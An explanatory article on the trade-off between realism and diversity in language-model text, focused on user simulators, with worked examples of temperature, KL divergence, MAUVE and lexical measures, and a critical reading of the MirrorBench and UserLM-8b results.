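# The trade-off between realism and diversity in language model text

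## What realism and diversity mean for generated text

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Researchers and companies often use them to imitate human writing, especially to play the customer or user in conversations with another AI system. Realism is how closely this text resembles what people write, and diversity is how much it varies. Published experiments have found different relationships between the two. In some, the models whose text looks most human produce less varied text than people do. In others, realism and diversity rise together, or the models' text is more varied than that of the people they imitate. The results differ partly because "realistic" and "diverse" each cover several properties, which researchers measure in different ways.

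### Sampling and temperature

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that follows "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This random draw, called sampling, is why the same prompt can yield different replies. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model defines a distribution over entire texts as well as over single tokens.

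Whoever runs the model can use a setting called temperature to sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the draw. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) describes this as raising each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. If the four words above were the whole vocabulary, a temperature of 0.5 would raise "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and lower "that" from 0.08 to 0.02, while a temperature of 2 would bring them to 0.35 and 0.15. At zero the model always picks the most likely word, and at very high temperatures all words become about equally likely.

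Raising the temperature makes text more varied, but it is a poor way to control diversity because high settings reduce coherence. Verine and colleagues explain why. At most points in a sentence, grammar and sense rule out nearly every word in the vocabulary, so people use those words with probability zero. A model gives each of them a small probability. Raising the temperature increases these probabilities, and there are so many such words that the total becomes significant. In the simplified case that Verine and colleagues analysed, coverage of human text commonly rises at first, peaks, and then falls below its level at a temperature of 1. The output keeps getting more varied, but much of the added variety is unlike human text. Applying temperature to whole texts instead of word by word tends to preserve coherence, according to *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), but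 sampling exactly from that distribution takes too much computation to be practical.

### The stages of training

The probabilities come from training, which developers carry out in stages. A base model has gone through only the first stage, pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, so it tends to continue a document rather than answer a question. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, responded with two sentences giving the president's name and terms of office.

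All training after the base model is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and continue next-word training on those pairs, so the model learns the question-and-answer format.

In preference tuning, raters compare two responses to a prompt and pick the better one, and training then makes responses like the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict the raters' choices as a score, then adjust the language model towards higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves, without a reward model. Lambert stresses that, unlike supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning acts on the whole response rather than on each next word, and also pushes the model away from the responses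 that raters rejected. The model therefore learns whatever raters habitually favour, including any typicality bias, which is a preference for familiar text over equally good unfamiliar text.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes one such recipe, in which a fixed rule-based checker replaces the learned reward model.

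An instruction-tuned model is a base model that post-training has turned into an assistant that follows instructions. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) post-trained one family of base models in three ways. The "Think" and "Instruct" versions each went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, while the "RL-Zero" version went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They also released the intermediate models. Such releases let researchers measure the same model before and after a given stage, which is the cleanest way to find out which stage changes its diversity.

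### What user simulators are for

A user simulator, which some papers call a "user proxy", is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation. Developers use simulators because real users are expensive and hard to recruit in large numbers. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes using simulators to check whether an update has broken an assistant, test how it uses tools, run stress tests that would be infeasible with people, and write synthetic dialogues for training the next assistant.

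Tests and training data are misleading if the simulated users in them are unlike real users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared about 1,000 real conversations between users and chatbots with simulated conversations about the same tasks. The simulated users tended to give more positive feedback, disclose more background and cause less friction than real users, so a chatbot tested on them could look better than it is.

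Diversity also matters because a deployed assistant talks to many kinds of people, including some who are curt, confused or annoyed. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that a user simulator needs to cover the range of users, because one that keeps producing similar messages can be a bad model of a population even when each message seems reasonable on its own.

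### Judged and distributional realism

Suppose a travel assistant asks, "Which dates?" Real users answer plainly ("3 to 7 May") with probability 0.5, answer vaguely ("sometime in spring") with probability 0.3, and complain ("I already told you") with probability 0.2. A simulator that always answers plainly would pass every test that checks one message at a time, because a real user might well have typed each of its replies. But it would never produce the vague answers and complaints that make up half of real behaviour.

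This simulator has high judged realism, meaning that a single text or conversation seems human to a human or model judge. But it has poor distributional realism, because the collection of its replies does not match the collection that people produce in the same situation.

More careful judges would still miss a model's lack of diversity. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, imagined a judge who knows how people write but not what the model is unable to write. If the model always gives the same acceptable reply, this judge does no better than chance at telling its replies from human ones, just as with a perfect model. A judge who also knew the model's distribution could do better. In the travel example, that judge would call every vague reply and every complaint human and every plain reply machine-made, and would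 be wrong only one time in four on an even mix of human and simulated replies.

Suppose the assistant books the trip after every plain answer, after half of the vague ones, and never after a complaint. Real users then get their booking 65% of the time, but testing with the always-plain simulator overstates this rate as 100%.

Distributional realism also has a weakness, because somebody must choose what to compare. Liu and colleagues used eight dimensions, including the user's intent, feedback, emotion, message length and errors, and a simulator can match people on one of these but not another. If a simulator matched the behaviour proportions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 exactly but worded every complaint like a press release, any judge would still find it unrealistic.

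### Three kinds of diversity, and the human level

Lexical diversity is how varied the words are within a text or a set of texts. The simplest measure divides the number of different words by the total number of words. Sample diversity is how much a model's answers differ when it receives the same prompt many times. Behavioural diversity is how much simulated users differ in what they do, for example in whether they complain, withhold details or leave early.

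A model can have plenty of one kind of diversity and little or none of another. The always-plain simulator might word its answer differently every time ("3 to 7 May", "arriving on the third, four nights"), which would give it plenty of sample diversity but no behavioural diversity. A simulator that drew on three stock sentences in the right proportions would have exactly human behavioural diversity and a tiny vocabulary. A model that returned the same richly worded paragraph to every request would score well on lexical diversity within the text but have no sample diversity. A report that a model is "less diverse than people" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of diversity.

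A diversity score also needs a human figure for comparison, because a simulator should match the human level rather than maximize diversity. Hathidara and colleagues compute their lexical scores by subtracting the average for real users from the simulator's value and dividing by the standard deviation among real users. A score of zero therefore matches the human average, and a simulator can score too high or too low.

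Generated text can be either less varied or more varied than human text, and both can occur in one experiment. On a standard index of lexical diversity, Liu and colleagues measured 59.0 for real users. Six simulators, made by prompting general-purpose models to act as users, scored between 112 and 153. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, scored 21.4. Ranking by diversity alone would put the prompted models first, although all of them were further from the human score than UserLM was. Output that is more repetitive than the human or reference distribution shows mode collapse, and output that is more varied shows over-dispersion.

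The term "mode collapse" comes from work on image generators in the 2010s. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) warned of a "Helvetica scenario" in which a generator turns many different random inputs into the same output, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) used both names for the problem. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) applied the term to a language model that gave nearly the same answer every time to odd questions. Text researchers in the 2010s also knew that changing a single model's temperature trades quality against diversity. In casual dialogue, Hashimoto and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 raised a quality score from 0.56 to 0.92 and cut a diversity score from 1.00 to 0.57. Newer work looks for a trade-off across different models. Hathidara and colleagues, for example, report a tension between judged realism and human-like vocabulary.

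### Measuring the gap: KL divergence and MAUVE

To compare two collections, researchers need a number for how far apart two probability distributions are. The usual starting point is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how badly one distribution stands in for another and is zero when they are identical. Write P for the distribution of what people do and Q for that of the simulator. Then

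KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over every possible reply x. For each reply, one takes the ratio between how often people give it and how often the simulator does, takes the logarithm, and averages the results with people's own frequencies as weights. The outcome is large when the simulator seldom or never does something that people do often.

KL(P‖Q) is large when the simulator misses what people do. Swapping the two distributions gives KL(Q‖P), which uses the simulator's frequencies as weights, so it is large when the simulator often does what people seldom or never do.

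The table gives both for the travel example, in bits (using base-2 logarithms). It also includes a simulator that is almost always plain and an over-dispersed one that does something no user does, such as answering in verse, in a quarter of its replies.

| | Real users | Always plain | Almost always plain | Over-dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Vague answer | 0.3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
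| Complaint | 0.2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Answer in verse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| KL(P‖Q), missing what people do | 0 | infinite | 1.85 | 0.51 |
| KL(Q‖P), doing what people do not | 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 | infinite |

The always-plain simulator has an infinite KL(P‖Q) because people sometimes complain and it never does. Its KL(Q‖P) is only 1 bit, because it answers plainly twice as often as people do. For the over-dispersed simulator, KL(Q‖P) is the infinite one. Kang and colleagues point out that pretraining amounts to minimising KL(P‖Q), where P is the distribution of text in the training collection. A base model is therefore penalised heavily for leaving out anything that people wrote, which is one reason to expect broad coverage from it.

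Ordinary KL divergence is awkward as a score for finished text because one missing kind of reply makes it infinite. The table shows that a small change in behaviour can move the score from 1.85 to infinity. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by comparing both people and the model with a blend of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The blend includes every kind of reply that people or the model give, so the calculation never divides by zero. For the always-plain simulator and an even blend, the probabilities in R are 0.75 for plain answers, 0.15 for vague ones and 0.10 for complaints. KL(P‖R) is then 0.21 bits and KL(Q‖R) is 0.42 bits.

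Moving λ from 0 to 1 yields a series of such pairs. Pillutla and colleagues convert each divergence into a value between 0 and 1 with the formula exp(−c · KL), where c is a scaling constant, and plot the pairs as a curve. MAUVE is the area under this curve. The score reaches 1 only when the two distributions are identical and drops for either kind of error, so a model cannot get a high score by producing only a safe subset of what people write.

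Real conversations are not already sorted into three kinds of reply, so MAUVE estimates the probabilities P and Q from a sample of human texts and a sample of model texts. A separate language model turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its features, and an algorithm groups all the texts into clusters. The share of each sample that falls in each cluster is used as the estimate of P or Q. The score therefore misses any difference that the clusters do not separate. If complaints and plain answers landed in the same cluster, for example, the score would miss much of the always-plain simulator's failure. Pillutla and colleagues found that the measure was robust to the choice of text representation and clustering method, and that it agreed with human ratings better than earlier measures did, on web text, news and stories from models of that time. Because MAUVE is a single number,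 it cannot distinguish a collapsed simulator from an over-dispersed one, so a low score has to be read alongside a measure of diversity and that measure's value for human text.

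## MirrorBench: six models imitating users in four datasets

The reported tension between judged realism and human-like vocabulary comes from MirrorBench, a benchmark for user simulators that Hathidara and colleagues at the software company SAP released in January 2026. It scores the same simulated conversations for how human the user seems and for how varied the user's words are. In their conclusion, they describe "a consistent realism-diversity trade-off", which would mean that as simulators gain in one property, they lose in the other. Elsewhere in the paper they call the two properties "partially decoupled", a much weaker claim that fits their results better.

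### How MirrorBench produces a conversation

The benchmark contains 795 conversations from four public datasets, with at most 200 from each. If a conversation has no stated user goal, a language model summarizes what the user wanted. The simulator receives the goal, but not the original conversation, and is told to write the next user message, matching the length, tone and specificity of real users. A second model plays the assistant. It is given the original conversation and told to answer much as the original assistant did. The two models take turns until the new conversation is as long as the original.

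Because the assistant is held to the original conversation, the simulated one stays close to it, and the two sets of user messages can be compared. Hathidara and colleagues checked by hand and found that fewer than 1% of the simulated conversations had drifted from the real ones.

The same design also limits how much simulated users can vary their behaviour. They cannot leave early, because the original conversation fixes the number of turns, and they cannot arrive with an unexpected purpose, because the goal supplies one. Hathidara and colleagues also acknowledge that the summarising model may smooth over incoherent or unusual behaviour. MirrorBench therefore provides little evidence about behavioural diversity. It provides none about sample diversity, because every model ran at a temperature of 0 and so gave essentially one version of each conversation.

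### The people behind the human conversations

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put their own questions to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In the ChatbotArena part of MirrorBench, one person asks for a JavaScript function that reads a block of binary data, and another types, without capital letters, a small logic puzzle about whether Joe is faster than Mark.

According to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), more than 13,000 volunteers created OASST1 by writing, labelling and ranking messages through a web app. They produced over 10,000 conversation trees, in which a message can have several alternative replies. Volunteers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages, and they knew that their messages would go into a public dataset.

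The users in QULAC (short for "questions for lack of clarity") are paid crowd workers in the United States. The dataset, described in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (2019), splits 198 search topics, such as "dinosaur", into 762 narrower needs. Each worker received a topic, one of its narrower needs and a clarifying question, such as whether the user would like to see some pictures. The worker imagined having searched for the topic with that need in mind, then answered the question. The answers average 8.21 words.

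*Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) describes ClariQ, which extends QULAC to 298 topics. Annotators rewrote the keyword searches as sentences, so "gmat prep classes" became "How to prepare for the GMAT?" Workers again answered one clarifying question on behalf of an imagined searcher, in 8.48 words on average. The dataset also has 499 three-turn exchanges between workers and a trained system, and about 1.6 million synthetic conversations made by combining separately collected questions and answers on the same topic.

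Only the ChatbotArena users were clearly asking their own questions. The other three datasets mostly contain messages that people wrote for a dataset, and in QULAC and ClariQ those people were acting out a need someone else had assigned. A simulator that perfectly matched the human text in ClariQ would therefore match crowd workers doing a short writing task.

### Five general-purpose models and USP

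Five of the simulators are general-purpose assistants prompted to play the user: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, Claude-4-Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini-2.5-Pro from Google, all from 2024 and 2025. A later version of the paper added a sixth simulator, USP, which its developers had trained for the role.

In *Know You First and Be You Better*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built USP (User Simulator with Implicit Profiles) from 94,874 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats with language models. They used GPT-4o to infer a profile of the user from each conversation, covering facts such as occupation and purpose as well as personality and language style. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train a model to write the user's messages from the profile and the conversation so far.

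A second stage trained USP by reinforcement learning with a two-part reward. One part, weighted 0.8, depended on whether a profile extracted from the simulated conversation matched the simulator's starting profile. The other, weighted 0.2, came from a detector of machine-written text and rewarded USP for messages that individually pass as human.

In a test of single replies, USP's messages scored 53.38 for similarity to the real user's message in meaning and 46.60 in style. GPT-4o, continuing the conversation without a profile, scored 40.24 and 13.75. PlatoLM, a simulator that Wang and colleagues trained on the same conversations without profiles, scored 39.37 and 43.11. Most of the gain in style therefore seems to come from training on real users' messages, while the profile seems to help mainly with meaning.

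Wang and colleagues report that USP beats its competitors in both "authenticity" and "diversity". Their diversity score is the distance between the simulated conversations and the real ones, after a program has turned each into a list of numbers, and a smaller distance is better. Both scores measure resemblance to the original conversations, and neither measures how widely USP's simulated users differ from one another. It is therefore unsurprising that the two scores improve together, and this is weak evidence against a trade-off.

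### Three scores for realism

In MirrorBench, a language model judge answers three kinds of question about the user's side of a conversation. The judge in the main experiment is Claude-4-Sonnet.

For GTEval, the judge reads the real conversation and the simulated one, knowing which is which, and scores from 0 to 1 how similar the two users are in style, tone and naturalness. A score of 0 means the simulated user is completely unlike the real one, and 0.5 means they are somewhat similar with noticeable differences. If the judge scores a conversation several times, GTEval is the average.

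Pairwise Indistinguishability hides the labels. The judge sees the two conversations in random order and picks the one with the more human user, or declares a tie. By default it does this three times for each pair. The simulator's win rate is

w = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / number of judgments,

and the reported figure, Δw, is the average win rate over all conversations minus 0.5. One win, one tie and one loss give w = 0.5 and Δw = 0.

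Δw is zero when the judge cannot tell the simulator from a person, and positive when the judge more often takes the simulator for the human. Hathidara and colleagues treat higher values as better throughout, so a simulator that the judge picks more often than the real person ranks above one that the judge cannot tell from a person. But a simulator with a Δw of 0.3 is easier to tell apart from people than one at zero, because a judge who knew about the bias could use it to identify the simulator.

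In Rubric-and-Reason, the judge reads the simulated conversation without a human one for comparison and answers yes or no on whether the user seems real. A short rubric asks for concise, natural language that does not sound scripted and has the tone and style of a real user. The score is the share of yes answers over two judgments. Conciseness therefore counts toward realism regardless of how concise the real users in a dataset were.

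The benchmark also checks how the judge behaves when there is nothing to detect, by having it compare a human conversation with itself and a simulated conversation with itself. GTEval should then be close to 1 and the pairwise win rate close to 0.5. An optional "calibrated" pairwise score uses these two controls as the ends of a new scale:

calibrated score = (w̄ − PP) / (HH − PP), cut off at 0 and 1,

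where w̄ is the simulator's average win rate, HH the result for human against human and PP the result for simulator against itself. The formula is fragile. Both controls should come out near 0.5, so the denominator should be near zero, and a tiny accident in either control can send the result to one end of the scale. The plain Δw, which the main comparison uses, is the safer figure.

### Three measures of vocabulary

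Each lexical measure first joins one user's messages into a single text and splits it into tokens. If a user writes "show me hotels" and then "show me beaches", the joined text has six words, four of them distinct, so the type-token ratio is 4/6, or about 0.67.

This simple ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words come round again. The first message alone has a ratio of 3/3. MATTR, the moving-average type-token ratio, deals with this by computing the ratio in a window of fixed length, moving the window along one token at a time and averaging:

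MATTR = [1 / (N − w + 1)] × Σ (Vᵢ / w).

N is the number of tokens in the text, w the length of the window and Vᵢ the number of different tokens in window i. With a window of four tokens, the example has three windows, whose ratios are 3/4, 3/4 and 4/4, so MATTR is 0.83. The standard window is 50 tokens.

Yule's K measures repetition, so a higher value means a less varied vocabulary. If f is the number of times that each different word occurs, then

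K = 10,000 × (Σ f² − N) / N².

In the example, "show" and "me" each occur twice and the other two words once. The sum of squares is 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10, and K is 10,000 × (10 − 6) / 36, or about 1,111. Removing the second "me" would lower K to 800, so a single word can change K a lot in very short texts.

HD-D asks how many different words would turn up in a random handful of tokens from the text. For a handful of size s,

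HD-D = (1/s) × Σ [1 − C(N − f, s) / C(N, s)],

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s tokens out of N, and the sum runs over the different words. The term in square brackets is the probability that a given word turns up at least once. With a handful of two from the example, that probability is 0.6 for "show" and for "me", and 0.33 for "hotels" and for "beaches". HD-D is then 1.87 / 2, or 0.93. The usual handful is 42 tokens.

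MirrorBench scales each conversation's value so that zero is the human average, then averages over all conversations. A score of zero therefore shows only that the simulator has the right average. If half of the real users have a MATTR of 0.6 and half have 0.8, a simulator that gives every user a MATTR of 0.7 gets a perfect score of zero, even though it has removed all the differences between terse, repetitive users and wordy, inventive ones.

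All three measures look at variety within one user's messages and never compare users with each other, a related gap that matters more for the supposed trade-off. If a simulator began all 200 conversations in a dataset with the same polite phrase, the scores would not reflect this as long as each user's own words were varied enough. Vocabulary can even become more varied while the range of meanings narrows.

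### Results on the four datasets

Hathidara and colleagues found much the same realism ranking for the five general-purpose models on every dataset. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet seemed most human, followed by GPT-4o, with GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 behind. On ClariQ and QULAC, the top two scored close to real users under Rubric-and-Reason, and both had clearly positive pairwise margins, meaning the judge tended to take the simulators for the real people.

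The variety of the simulators' vocabulary depended strongly on the dataset and did not follow this ranking. On QULAC, every simulator used less varied language than the human users by all three measures. On ClariQ, several used more varied language than the humans, with Claude-4-Sonnet and GPT-5 furthest above the human level. Differences from the human users were smaller on ChatbotArena and OASST1.

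To check whether the realism scores were stable, Hathidara and colleagues repeated the runs for three of the simulators, five times on ChatbotArena and three times on each of the other datasets. The table gives the average GTEval scores from those repeats.

| Simulator | ChatbotArena | OASST1 | QULAC | ClariQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.610 | 0.618 | 0.502 | 0.296 |
| GPT-4o | 0.554 | 0.614 | 0.351 | 0.239 |
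| Claude-4-Sonnet | 0.445 | 0.490 | 0.288 | 0.210 |

Claude-4-Sonnet comes last on all four datasets. This contradicts the main text, where it shares the lead with Gemini-2.5-Pro on all three judge scores and GPT-4o is generally behind. Variation between runs cannot account for the difference, because the largest standard deviation across repeats was 0.016, while Claude-4-Sonnet trails GPT-4o by 0.109 on ChatbotArena and 0.124 on OASST1. The small standard deviations are weaker evidence than they look, though, because models at a temperature of 0 mostly give the same output on each run, and several conditions have a standard deviation of 0.000.

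If the table is right, the realism ranking depends on which of the three judge scores a reader prefers. Claude-4-Sonnet's imitated users seem human to the judge, but they resemble the particular people they are meant to imitate less closely than GPT-4o's do.

GTEval scores are lowest on ClariQ, between 0.21 and 0.30, so the judge found the simulated users there quite unlike the real ones. Yet ClariQ is one of the two datasets where the judge preferred Claude-4-Sonnet's and Gemini-2.5-Pro's users to the real ones in the blind comparison. These verdicts can both be correct. A crowd worker's eight-word answer to an artificial question may not match the judge's idea of a person talking to a chatbot, and a simulator that does match it will win. If so, a high pairwise score is evidence that a simulator fits the judge's expectations, but little evidence that it resembles the people in the dataset.

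### How far to trust the judge

Claude-4-Sonnet is both the judge and one of the models being judged. Language models sometimes rate text from their own family more highly, and an experiment in the paper gives some reason for concern. Hathidara and colleagues had four models judge the ChatbotArena conversations in which GPT-4o played the user. GTEval scores ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81, with the highest given by GPT-4o to its own messages. In the pairwise test, GPT-4o and GPT-5 preferred the simulated user to the real one, while Claude-4-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro showed no preference or preferred the real user. Rubric-and-Reason scores were 0.96 to 0.98 with the two OpenAI judges and 0.79 to 0.82 with the other two.

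Changing the judge therefore moved one simulator's GTEval score by about 0.36, compared with a gap of 0.165 between the best and worst simulators on ChatbotArena in the repeated runs. Only GPT-4o played the user in this experiment, so the results can't distinguish a judge that is generous to every simulator from one that favours some of them, or show whether the order of the simulators would change. Testing this would require every judge to score every simulator. Hathidara and colleagues chose Claude-4-Sonnet as the judge because its scores were conservative and well spread out, but it could be strict towards GPT-4o and still lenient towards itself. They recommend using several judges.

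MirrorBench also compared the judge with human annotators, who rated between 50 and 100 conversations in each of four combinations of simulator and dataset without knowing the judge's scores. Agreement was moderate to fairly strong. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the conversations in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was between 0.61 and 0.70 for GTEval and between 0.53 and 0.67 for the pairwise test. None of the four combinations included QULAC.

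This is decent evidence that the judge can tell which conversations are more convincing. It does not settle whether the judge favours its own conversations, because each correlation covers only one simulator. If Claude-4-Sonnet added 0.2 to the score of every conversation in which it had played the user, the order within that set would stay the same, and so would the correlation.

Changing the assistant model mattered much less. On ChatbotArena, the simulators ranked in almost the same order whether the assistant was GPT-4o, Claude-4-Sonnet or Gemini-2.5-Pro, with one pair swapping places on GTEval.

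Another experiment shortened the goal from a full description to a bare topic. The pairwise score stayed high, but the GTEval score fell. The logic puzzle from ChatbotArena illustrates why. The real user says that Mark is faster than Mary and Mary is faster than Joe, then asks whether Joe is faster than Mark. Given the full goal, GPT-4o asks nearly the same thing, but it reverses the question and writes a tidy sentence with capital letters. Given only the topic, it asks whether Usain Bolt or a cheetah is faster. A person might well ask that, so the message does well in a test of whether it sounds human, but it isn't what the real user wanted to know.

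Hathidara and colleagues take this as a sign that a detailed goal does not leak the answer, since both scores would otherwise have dropped together. The GTEval judge is instructed to ignore content and assess style, tone and fit with the context, yet the score fell when the main change was in the question. GTEval evidently also gives higher scores to simulators that pursue the right purpose, which the goal provides.

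### Why QULAC and ClariQ point in opposite directions

Hathidara and colleagues suggest that diversity is low on QULAC because of the kind of task: simulators answer clarifying questions in a more templated way than people do. But ClariQ is also a collection of answers to clarifying questions, some of them the same as QULAC's. Its workers had nearly the same instructions and wrote answers of nearly the same length. If the task were the cause, both datasets should show a shortfall, yet they show opposite results.

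Text length is a plausible alternative explanation for the shortfall on QULAC. Its conversations average two turns, so a typical user's entire text is a short search query and an answer of about eight words. That is far shorter than the 50-token window used by MATTR or the 42-token sample used by HD-D. If a program instead computes the ratio over the whole text, the score again depends on length, which MATTR is meant to prevent. A simulator that writes two complete sentences where the worker wrote a fragment will repeat "I", "the" or "to" and so score as less diverse, even if its phrasing is fresh. Comparing simulated and human texts cut to equal length would show how much of the shortfall remains.

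The human text in ClariQ may be unusually repetitive. If MirrorBench's sample includes the synthetic conversations, each "user" in them is a series of answers that workers wrote separately. Each worker had seen only one question, so the answers restate the same need, which people in a continuous conversation would not normally do. This would make human diversity artificially low, and a simulator that carried on a normal conversation would exceed it.

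Neither explanation is certain, and Yule's K, which has no window, also shows the shortfall on QULAC. But K is unstable on short texts, as the example above shows, which is why Hathidara and colleagues report wider margins of error for it. The paper's best evidence for a loss of diversity is its claim that every simulator falls below human diversity on QULAC, but the texts there are too short for the measures to work as intended.

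### Trade-off or partial decoupling

Even if we accept the scores as they are, the pattern across models does not look like a trade-off. The table shows Hathidara and colleagues' summary of the five general-purpose simulators across all datasets.

| Simulator | Judged realism | Vocabulary compared with real users |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | leading | among the closest |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | leading | tends to be more varied |
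| GPT-4o | middle | among the closest |
| GPT-OSS-120B | trailing | generally further away |
| GPT-5 | trailing | generally further away |

Gemini-2.5-Pro does well on both realism and human-like vocabulary, while GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 do badly on both. Only Claude-4-Sonnet seems to gain realism at the expense of a human-like vocabulary, usually because its vocabulary is too varied. The GTEval repeats weaken even this case, because there Claude-4-Sonnet is the least realistic of the three simulators tested and its vocabulary is the furthest from the human level. By the GTEval score, the simulators most like real users in style are also closest to them in the variety of their words.

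Five or six models are too few to establish a positive relationship either. They differ in developer, size and training, any of which could affect both realism and diversity, so comparing finished models cannot test the trade-off, however many conversations each produces. A test would make one simulator more realistic, by changing its prompt or training, and then measure how its diversity changed.

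Realism and diversity are better described as "partially decoupled". A simulator's judged realism does not reliably show whether its vocabulary matches that of real users, and the direction of the mismatch varies by dataset. This is a good reason to report both kinds of score, as Hathidara and colleagues recommend. They also acknowledge that their diversity measures capture only the surface of the text and miss, for example, how users correct misunderstandings or take the initiative.

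## Models trained to write like real users: UserLM-8b and DIAL

Researchers can make a simulator more realistic by training it on what real users wrote. This tests the trade-off more directly than MirrorBench does, because researchers can measure the same model's diversity before and after training. The result depends on what the training rewards. Training on real users' messages can increase both realism and diversity, but too much of it can make a model repeat common phrases. Training a model to raise a judge's score is riskier, and most researchers who tried it did not report how it affected diversity.

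### How UserLM-8b learns the user's turns

In October 2025, Naous, Laban and colleagues introduced UserLM-8b, an 8-billion-parameter model that simulates users, in *Flipping the Dialogue*. They trained it on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Removing near-duplicates left 384,336 English conversations, about 90% of which went into the training set. They split the data by user, so the test conversations came from people the model had never seen.

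Naous and colleagues trained a model to write the user's turns in a conversation instead of the assistant's. A conversation in which the user sends two messages gives three training examples. In the first, the model sees the user's goal and learns to produce the opening message. In the second, it also sees the opening message and the assistant's reply, and learns to produce the follow-up. In the third, it sees the whole conversation and learns to produce a special token that means the user has left.

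GPT-4o wrote the goals by summarising each conversation in general terms. In early trials, a model with a fully detailed goal repeated it, and a model with no goal could not be steered towards a particular task. A general goal leaves the wording and the order of details to the simulator.

Naous and colleagues measured the fit with real users by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent, on average, to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. On the user messages in PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.42 when given the goal. The figure was 30.16 for USP (the trained simulator that also appears in MirrorBench), 36.29 for the instruction-tuned Llama model of the same size and 40.86 for the base model from which UserLM-8b started. Starting the same training from the instruction-tuned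 model gave a much worse perplexity of 27.25.

Like KL(P‖Q), perplexity on real messages also reflects how well a model covers what people write.

### Word choice, pace and information

Naous and colleagues then compared UserLM-8b with general-purpose models prompted to play a user who is brief, spreads information over several turns and makes occasional typos. They sampled 2,000 opening messages from each simulator and measured the share of words that any two messages did not have in common. For example, "Fix my Python code" and "fix my essay" contain five different words and share two of them, so they would differ by 60%.

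By this measure, real users scored 94.0%, UserLM-8b 94.6% and GPT-4o 74.4%. Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, gave real users' messages an average score of 90 out of 100 for being human. UserLM-8b's messages scored 80 and GPT-4o's scored 3. UserLM-8b is therefore more realistic and more diverse than GPT-4o, and almost exactly as diverse as real users. GPT-4o's lower diversity may be partly due to message length, because longer messages share more common words such as "the" and "to".

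In the second comparison, each simulator held whole conversations with GPT-4o as the assistant. The simulator played a user who wanted help solving a mathematics problem or writing a short Python program. There were 65 tasks, and UserLM-8b attempted each one ten times.

| | GPT-4o-mini as user | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats required information | 31.8% | 9.4% | 54.3% |
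| Leaves out unnecessary information | 10.9% | 14.6% | 37.7% |
| Adds demands of its own | 9.5% | 1.1% | 43.8% |
| Range of conversation length, in turns | 3.7–5.7 | 4.0–5.4 | 2.1–6.7 |
| Difference in words between simulations of the same task | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o's score as assistant | 73.2 | 74.6 | 57.4 |

UserLM-8b is the most varied simulator in word choice, pace and the information it gives. Variation in word choice is a form of sample diversity, since it is measured across repeated simulations of one task, while variation in pace and information is behavioural diversity. The table has no human figures for these measures, so it is unclear whether UserLM-8b matches real users or varies more than they do.

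In Liu and colleagues' comparison, however, UserLM's lexical diversity was far below that of real users. This may be because each simulated user repeats its own words, even though the users differ from one another. UserLM's habit of restating requirements fits this explanation, and a comparison of opening messages would not detect such repetition.

### Why GPT-4o's score fell

GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6 to 57.4 when UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the user. Naous and colleagues conclude that assistants struggle with realistic users, so tests with prompted simulators overestimate how good assistants are. This is plausible, but no real users attempted the 65 tasks, so nobody knows which score is closer to the one GPT-4o would get with real users.

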